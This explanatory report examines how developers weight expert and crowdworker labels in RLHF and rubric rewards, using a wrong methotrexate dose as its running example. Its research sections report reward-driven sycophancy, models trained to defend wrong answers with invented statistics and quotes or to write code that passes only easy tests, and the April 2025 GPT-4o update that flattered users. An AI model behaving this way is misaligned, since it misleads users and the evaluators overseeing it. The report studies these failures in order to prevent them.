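The points add up to 32 when the minus sign is ignored. The daily answer gets 3 + 2 = 5 points, for a reward of 5/32, or 0.16. The weekly answer gets 7 + 4 points for what it contains and 10 for avoiding the daily dose, for a reward of 21/32, or 0.66. (HealthBench's own scoring would give the daily answer −5/22, or about −23 per cent, and the weekly answer 11/22, or 50 per cent.) If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the optimal model gives the weekly answer about 148 times as often as the daily one. Three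 crowdworkers can't outvote the pharmacist because this method doesn't use votes.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation and compares it with an implicit version, in which a model judge sees the whole rubric, with each item labeled by importance, and gives one overall score. With implicit aggregation, the developer doesn't have to tune point values but can't tell from the rubric how the judge will weigh a wrong dose against a warm tone.

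Training on expert-written criteria now extends beyond small experiments. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, covers work that used expert-written rubrics as rewards for models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. It also cites a project in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with definite answers worked better than using either alone.

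### Points take over from vote weights

During training, the pharmacist's criterion now applies to every response the model writes to that prompt, which uses expert time much more efficiently than labelling pairs. Mistakes also have wider effects, because an outdated maximum dose in a rubric rewards the wrong dose in thousands of responses, whereas a mislabelled pair affects only one comparison. Several experts should therefore check the criteria that carry the most points.

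The developer still has to decide how much an expert's judgment should count, now through the choice of criteria and the points assigned to them. For example, a longer answer might recommend a daily dose but meet every positive criterion in the table except the weekly schedule. It would earn 15 of the 32 points, or 0.47, which is less than the weekly answer's 0.66. The pharmacist might then add six sensible criteria worth three points each, on blood tests, alcohol, folic acid, missed doses, storage and pregnancy. If the long answer covers all six and the short one covers none, the rewards become 33/50 = 0.66 for the daily dose and 21/50 = 0.42 for the weekly one. With the same KL coefficient, the optimal model then favors the dangerous answer by about 11 to one.

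In this example, the criteria for matters such as tone and storage advice together outweigh the one for a fatal dose, though nobody believes that any of them matters more. The rubric has 12 items, about the usual length in HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory because strengths can make up for faults. The benchmark in *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a response that meets too few of the 30 criteria for a case, but a response with a lethal dose could still meet enough of the others. A safer rule is to give a reward of zero to any response that contains the wrong schedule, however many other points it earns.

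A physician's training prepares them well to write the criterion about the dose, but it's less clear that it prepares them to decide that the dose deserves ten points and warmth two. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for not explaining transparently why one item outweighs another, so that different physicians may have applied different standards. It proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. This would help with doses, but guidelines rarely cover how much a patient values a kind explanation.

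Rubrics don't always make judgments more accurate. The practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* ranked answers less accurately with rubrics than by comparing them directly. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older research on educational testing, which found that raters fall back on overall impressions when criteria are vague. It also lists ProfBench and PRBench, which apply weighted rubrics written by experts in other professions, so the same problems are likely to arise outside medicine.

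Preference labels can help correct a rubric. For example, experts' overall judgments can reveal that a rubric gives too many points to length. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used preferences from 16 people with at least a master's degree to train a model that writes rubrics. At least three people compared each pair of research reports and the majority decided the label, so a fault that only one of three experts notices will not make it into the rubric.

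### The market for expert annotators

Writing rubrics and comparing responses has become a large business. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI developers, reached a $10 billion valuation in three years. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and tens of thousands of its recruits work for them part-time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among Mercor's competitors.

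Recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts some workers' pay at $1,000. Typical earnings look much lower. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which averages about $133 a day each.

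Pay rates at the low end can also change suddenly. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project with thousands of workers and offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21, according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025), which cites *Business Insider*.

An attorney paid 400 dollars an hour costs 25 times as much as someone paid 16 dollars. In the earlier routing example, the expert's label carried eight times as much information as the crowdworker's, so at these rates the same amount of information would cost about three times as much from the expert if both took equally long over a comparison. This helps explain the appeal of rubrics. If an attorney spends an hour on a rubric and the developer uses it to grade 1,000 responses, the attorney's time costs 40 cents per response.

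Working conditions may affect the quality of labels as well as their price. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of workers for an investigation in The Verge, and Longreads' summary describes their work as precarious and often badly paid. Earnings depend partly on meeting each platform's opaque productivity metrics. If those metrics reward speed, a pharmacist has a reason not to look up an unfamiliar dose. When workers lose a project without warning, the project also loses their experience with its instructions, and their replacements have no track record from which to estimate reliability. These effects are plausible, but the reporting describes workers' experiences and does not measure the accuracy of their labels.

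Vendors also make adaptive routing harder. Lambert writes that developers must book annotators weeks ahead for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that a small contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Developers use the first batches mostly for calibration and discard more of that data than they do from later batches. Finding out in week three that a reward model is uncertain about medication is of little use for routing if the pharmacists are booked for week eight. A developer can allow for this by reserving some expert hours in advance and choosing the comparisons later.

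### What developers keep to themselves

Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences. The balance between human labels and labels written by other models is unknown for the latest models.

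Some of the secrecy is contractual. Vendors' default terms often prohibit developers from publishing the data they buy, and Advisor Perspectives reports that Mercor's contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Developers also have a commercial reason to hide what they hire experts to teach their models.

OpenAI has published a fair amount about its health work. In a June 2026 post, it reports that more than 260 physicians, in 60 countries and 26 specialities, have reviewed more than 700,000 responses, or about 2,700 each. Their feedback is turned into rubrics and evaluation criteria. With that many reviews per person, OpenAI could estimate individual physicians' reliability far better than Nvidia could with HelpSteer3. But OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it does so, what happens when physicians disagree, or how far it uses their rubrics as training rewards as well as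 tests.

The most important figure missing from laboratories' reports is the weight of expert judgments relative to everyone else's. A chatbot's training may combine physicians' criteria with crowdworkers' preferences, user ratings and scores from model judges. The number of labels from each group would not be enough to determine their weight, because a small set of expert labels can dominate if the developer trains on it last or repeats it many times, and a large set can have little effect if its reward has a small coefficient. An outsider would need the coefficient on each reward, the order of the training stages and the rule for resolving conflicts to judge how much a pharmacist's objection to daily methotrexate counts.

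## How the choices show in the model's behaviour

A developer who knows how much each group's labels count can estimate what the trained model will do. Take pairs of medication answers in which the more polished answer is wrong. Suppose crowdworkers prefer the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time and experts 10 per cent of the time, and crowdworkers supply 80 per cent of the labels. The share of all labels that favour the wrong answer is

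$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.1=0.58$$

A reward model fitted to labels that favour the wrong answer 58 per cent of the time scores that answer ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, above the correct one. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the wrong answer by e^(0.323/0.1), or about 25. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal model gives the wrong one 96 per cent of the time.

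The table shows what happens if the developer counts each expert label more than once.

| Weight of each expert label | Weighted share for the wrong answer | Odds of wrong to correct after training | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 50% | Even | 50% |
| 2.5 | 47% | 1 to 3.4 | 23% |
| 3 | 44% | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 to 58 | 2% |

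Raising the weight from 1.5 to 2.5 changes the weighted share by only seven percentage points but cuts wrong answers from 81 to 23 per cent. A developer could easily pick either weight without much thought. With a KL coefficient of 1, the model would match the weighted shares, so the same change would have a much smaller effect.

If crowdworkers supply a share $n_c$ of the labels and prefer the wrong answer with probability $c$, and experts supply a share $n_e$ and prefer it with probability $e$, the behaviour flips at an expert weight of

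$$w^*=\frac{n_c\,(c-0.5)}{n_e\,(0.5-e)}$$

which is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in the example. The developer has to estimate these probabilities, and the estimates may be poor. If the figure of 70 per cent came from 60 pairs with one crowd label each, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 58 to 82 per cent, and the tipping point could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2. A weight of 2.5 might then leave the model preferring the wrong answer.

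The effect also depends on the starting model. If it gives the wrong schedule only 1 per cent of the time, training on the unweighted labels raises that rate to about 20 per cent. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, the rate rises to 2.5 per cent.

### Rare answers with very high scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general version of this calculation. They studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the formula works for any unwanted behaviour. If the starting model produces wrong answers with probability $p$, training changes that probability by

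$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{wrong}}-m_{\text{right}})}{Z}$$

where $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the wrong or the right answers, $Z$ is its average over all answers, $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the KL coefficient. In the example the two averages are 25 and 1 if the correct answer scores zero, $Z$ is 13, and the probability rises by 46 percentage points, from 50 to 96 per cent.

Because the formula averages exponentials, a few wrong answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correct answer scores 1, 99% of wrong answers score 0, and the remaining 1%, which are unusually persuasive, score 2. Wrong answers then average only 0.02, so a developer who compared only average scores would expect training to help. With a KL coefficient of 1, training does favour the correct answers. With 0.1, it favours the wrong ones by about 220 to one, and nearly all of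 those are the persuasive kind.

Shapira and colleagues checked how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the false belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses from an ordinary model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

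They suggest that annotators may cause this tilt by sharing the user's misconception. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the tilt is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as in Anthropic's early data collection.

### Confident wording hides errors

An answer can look polished because it is well laid out or because it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) separated tone from accuracy by instructing language models to answer in different styles, such as cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and could check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a subset of the answers.

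| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the rise from 20.3 to 24.6 per cent amounts to two or three answers and could be chance. The gap between the two groups is much too large to be chance. The researchers were not experts in the subjects of the answers either, so the gap may be due more to careful checking than to knowledge.

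Crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68). Training on such ratings would therefore tend to reward a confident tone, which makes errors harder for crowdworkers to see in the next round. Hosking and colleagues found some sign of this in Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF and sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

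### What lay ratings do to a model

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *PRISM-X*. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the pooled ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries, and a second version that learned each person's preferences separately. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the same people talked to both trained versions, the original model, and a model prompted with their personal details, without knowing which was which.

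People liked the trained models better than the original. They chose the pooled version's first reply in 28.5 per cent of trials and the original's in 22.0 per cent. After a full conversation, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale. Learning individual preferences improved on the pooled version only slightly.

First replies grew from about 306 characters to 355. On scales from 1 to 10, a language model rated the two trained versions 0.50 points higher than the untrained ones for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for acting like a friend and 0.46 higher for giving specific content. People rewarded all three traits, specific content most. Longer replies also won more often, and much of the pooled version's advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

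The model evidently learned some things from lay ratings that a developer would want and others that a developer probably would not. A shift of half a point on a ten-point scale is modest, but the researchers trained a small model only once, on other models' replies of under 50 words. They did not train a version on experts' ratings or check whether the answers were correct.

### Rewards from judges who cannot check

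Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. One 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Another of the same size wrote short programs.

The people who judged the results did not supply the training labels. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on general chatbot preferences and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot.

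Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
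| Reading, task judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' true accuracy, but evaluators approved more of the outputs because the models had become better at defending wrong ones, for instance by inventing statistics or quotations from the story. Programs written by the trained models were also harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing most of the full set. After training, the evaluators still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

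A later re-analysis casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiments' code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the stories at all. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward did not measure whether its answers were correct, so persuasion was the main thing left to learn. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

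A rerun of the setting with general preferences used a newer model, full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it went from about 52 to 50. With the newer model but stories cut as in the original, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The rerun did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

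Wen's team stands by its claim. The team argues that many companies also truncate text, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long source. Its reply is printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique.

The critics are right that this is a poor model of ordinary RLHF, where developers normally give the reward model the text it needs. It more closely matches a crowdworker choosing between a daily and a weekly dose without knowing the drug. In both cases, the judgment can depend only on how convincing the answer sounds. The rerun suggests that supplying the missing information changes what the model learns, which is encouraging for anyone planning to show crowdworkers the correct schedule. But the missing information here was a story, and no experiment in this exchange compared expert labels with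 lay labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings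 probably made the problem worse, since they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, which the release process didn't test for. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures from users. It went with the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

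These testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. They were not doctors or psychologists, so the episode provides little evidence about professional knowledge. In Coyne's terms, they were judging as the developer would, while the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings recorded what users liked in the moment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, said that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

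OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. It also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. That last change matters most for mixed labels, because it lets a small group of careful judges stop a release even if millions of users favour it.

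The account does not include the weight of the thumbs signal or how the model would have behaved without it. The user ratings probably contributed to the failure, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

### Changing only the labels

The best test of expert labels would be to train two identical models on the same pairs, one with experts' labels and one with crowdworkers'. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) came close to this by varying how much guidance annotators had. One group learned to judge behaviour by regret, which is roughly how far it falls short of the best available choices. A control group was not taught this. Reward functions fitted to the taught group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often. The taught annotators had no professional training, so this result supports giving better instructions at least as much as hiring experts.

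Changing the source of the labels doesn't always change how well the model performs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o with labels from a crude rule that the larger model's response is always better. The two methods disagreed on almost a fifth of the response pairs, yet the resulting models performed about equally well on every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2.

The pooled example suggests that one reason is that the effect of disagreements depends on where they fall. If they are scattered over many kinds of prompt, each kind still has a clear majority for the same answer, so training produces much the same model. But a far smaller number can reverse the model's answers about medication doses if they all concern doses, while leaving its average score unchanged.

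MultiPref has labels from two experts and two crowdworkers for each pair, which allows a direct comparison. A researcher could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', keeping the pairs, their order and every setting the same. The researcher could also split the crowdworkers' labels into two sets, with one label per pair in each, and train a model on each set to measure how much two samples from the same group differ by chance. About 26 per cent of the individual labels are ties, according to *ResponseRank*, so the comparison would have less data than the dataset's size suggests. The results would also be more informative about general chat than about medicine.

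### Too much weight on experts

A single weight on expert labels applies to every pair on which experts and crowdworkers disagree, including pairs where the experts are no more likely to be right. If a weight of 4 is enough to correct the doses, a developer who raises it to 10 to be safe also gives the experts more influence over those pairs.

When both answers in a pair give the correct dose but one is friendlier, crowdworkers prefer the friendlier one 70 per cent of the time and experts 40 per cent. By the same formula, the model starts to favour the less friendly answer once the expert weight passes 8. The model therefore gets both the dose and the tone right at any weight between 2 and 8, and a weight near 4 leaves a comfortable margin on each side.

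If only 20 per cent of the experts prefer the friendlier answer, that range shrinks to between 2 and 2.7. At a weight of 4, the model would give the correct dose 98 per cent of the time but choose the friendlier of two correct answers only 12 per cent of the time. No single weight works well here, so the developer would have to weight the experts heavily on correctness and lightly on tone, which requires separate labels for each.

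There is less evidence for this risk than for the opposite one, and most of it is indirect. As a check, Wen's team also trained models on the true answers. Accuracy rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the model did not learn to explain itself well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Rewarding correctness alone can therefore produce a model whose correct answers don't persuade people, at least when the answer comes with an argument.

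People may give low ratings to a model that hedges. Hosking's cautious answers contained the fewest errors by the researchers' count, but crowdworkers rated them lowest for quality. The low ratings were partly deserved, because the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent. An expert who worries about liability might well prefer a reply that sends every patient to a doctor, but that reply is no help to a patient who wants to know whether to take a tablet tonight.

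Giving experts' labels more weight may also make a model's answers more technical. In Afolabi's study, laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's medical answers harder to understand when physicians thought them more accurate. In creative writing, *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that a language model's scores for novelty matched the preferences of both experts and crowds, while its scores for pragmaticality (how well an expression works in its context) matched only the crowds' preferences. Both projects compared judgements, however, and neither trained a model on the experts' choices.

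Some developers have deliberately done the opposite. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used DPO with doctors' original answers as the rejected responses and more soothing rewrites as the preferred ones. This is reasonable if each rewrite keeps all of the doctor's medical content. If a rewrite drops a warning to make the reply gentler, the model learns to drop warnings. A doctor should therefore compare the two versions before the pair is used for training.

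The right balance also depends on who is using the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference". A tool for hospital pharmacists can be terser than one for their patients, but both must give the correct dose.

### Checks on the trained model

Developers have to test the language model's own answers as well as the reward model's accuracy. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) gives an example from robotics, in which a simulated arm had to open a drawer. The researchers trained a scorer on human preference labels, and it predicted held-out comparisons with 97 per cent accuracy, better than any other scorer they trained. When the planner searched gently for actions with high scores, the drawer opened in all 20 runs. When it searched harder, the drawer stayed shut in all 20, because the arm pulled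 about 10 cm short of the handle. The labels were accurate for the behaviour people had seen, but they did not cover the behaviour that the harder search found. Lowering the KL coefficient similarly pushes a language model harder towards high scores.

#### Separate test sets

The developer should hold out one test set with expert labels and another with crowd labels, and never average the two scores. In the opening example, a reward model that always prefers the wrong answer agrees with 70 per cent of crowd labels and 10 per cent of expert labels. One that always prefers the correct answer agrees with 30 per cent of crowd labels and 90 per cent of expert labels. On a pooled test set with the same 80–20 mix as the training data, the first scores 58 per cent and the second 42 per cent, so the developer would pick the dangerous one.

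If such pairs make up 5 per cent of the test set, the difference shrinks to 0.8 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Each test set therefore needs separate results for high-risk subjects. All pairs from the same prompt should go together into either training or testing, since a model trained on one methotrexate pair will do better on the next.

#### Several expert weights

Next, the developer can retrain the reward model with expert weights of, say, 1, 2, 4 and 8, keeping everything else the same. The developer should rescale the weights to add up to the same total each time. Otherwise a higher expert weight also makes every training step larger, and the two effects are hard to tell apart. Training each version twice with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

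Reward models take fairly little compute to train, so the developer can try many weights and then run the full pipeline for the two or three that look most different. If the share of wrong doses is low and steady for weights from 3 to 6, a weight in the middle of that range is a sensible choice. If the share jumps between weights of 2 and 2.5, the model's behaviour depends on a number that the developer cannot estimate that precisely. It would then be safer to have a pharmacist settle the correct schedule and relabel those pairs.

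#### Pairs whose winner flips

Scoring the same pairs of answers with two of these reward models shows where the extra weight on expert labels changes which answer scores higher. An expert who isn't told which weight favoured which answer can then sort those pairs into ones where the new winner is more accurate and ones where it is merely shorter, drier or more technical. If most of the changes are matters of style, the weight is applied too broadly, and the developer should restrict it to certain subjects or to judgements of correctness.

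Some pairs will flip by chance because their scores were nearly equal. Comparing two models trained with the same weight but different seeds shows how many to expect. If 40 pairs flip between those two models and 50 flip between weights of 1 and 4, the change in weight has had very little effect.

#### The most confident answers

Finally, experts should grade answers from the finished model, starting with those it gives most confidently, such as answers in assured language and answers that hardly change when the developer asks the same question many times. In the opening example, the model gives the wrong dose in about 19 of every 20 samples, so asking again would seem to confirm it. Experts should also grade answers with very high reward scores, where persuasive errors tend to be more common, and a random sample of answers to estimate the overall error rate.

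The graders should have time to look things up, unlike Wen's evaluators, and should not be the people whose labels trained the model. If they also grade answers from before training, without being told which are which, the results show whether training made errors more or less common. If experts find no errors in 100 randomly chosen answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 answers without an error, and checking for errors as serious as a fatal dose may take many more.

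It also helps to know whether experts are more likely to agree with the reward model's ranking when the gap between its scores is large. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), nine professional writers each ranked sets of three texts, and the researchers compared the writers' choices with the gaps between the reward model's scores. A developer can do the same with pharmacists. If the pharmacists agree with the model's ranking no more often when the gap is large than when it is small, the scores are a poor guide to which answers need checking.

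Lay readers should judge the same final answers for clarity and tone, so that the developer can see any loss of readability alongside any gain in accuracy. Before seeing the results, the developer should decide which failures will block a release. A wrong methotrexate schedule should block it, no matter how much users liked the reply.
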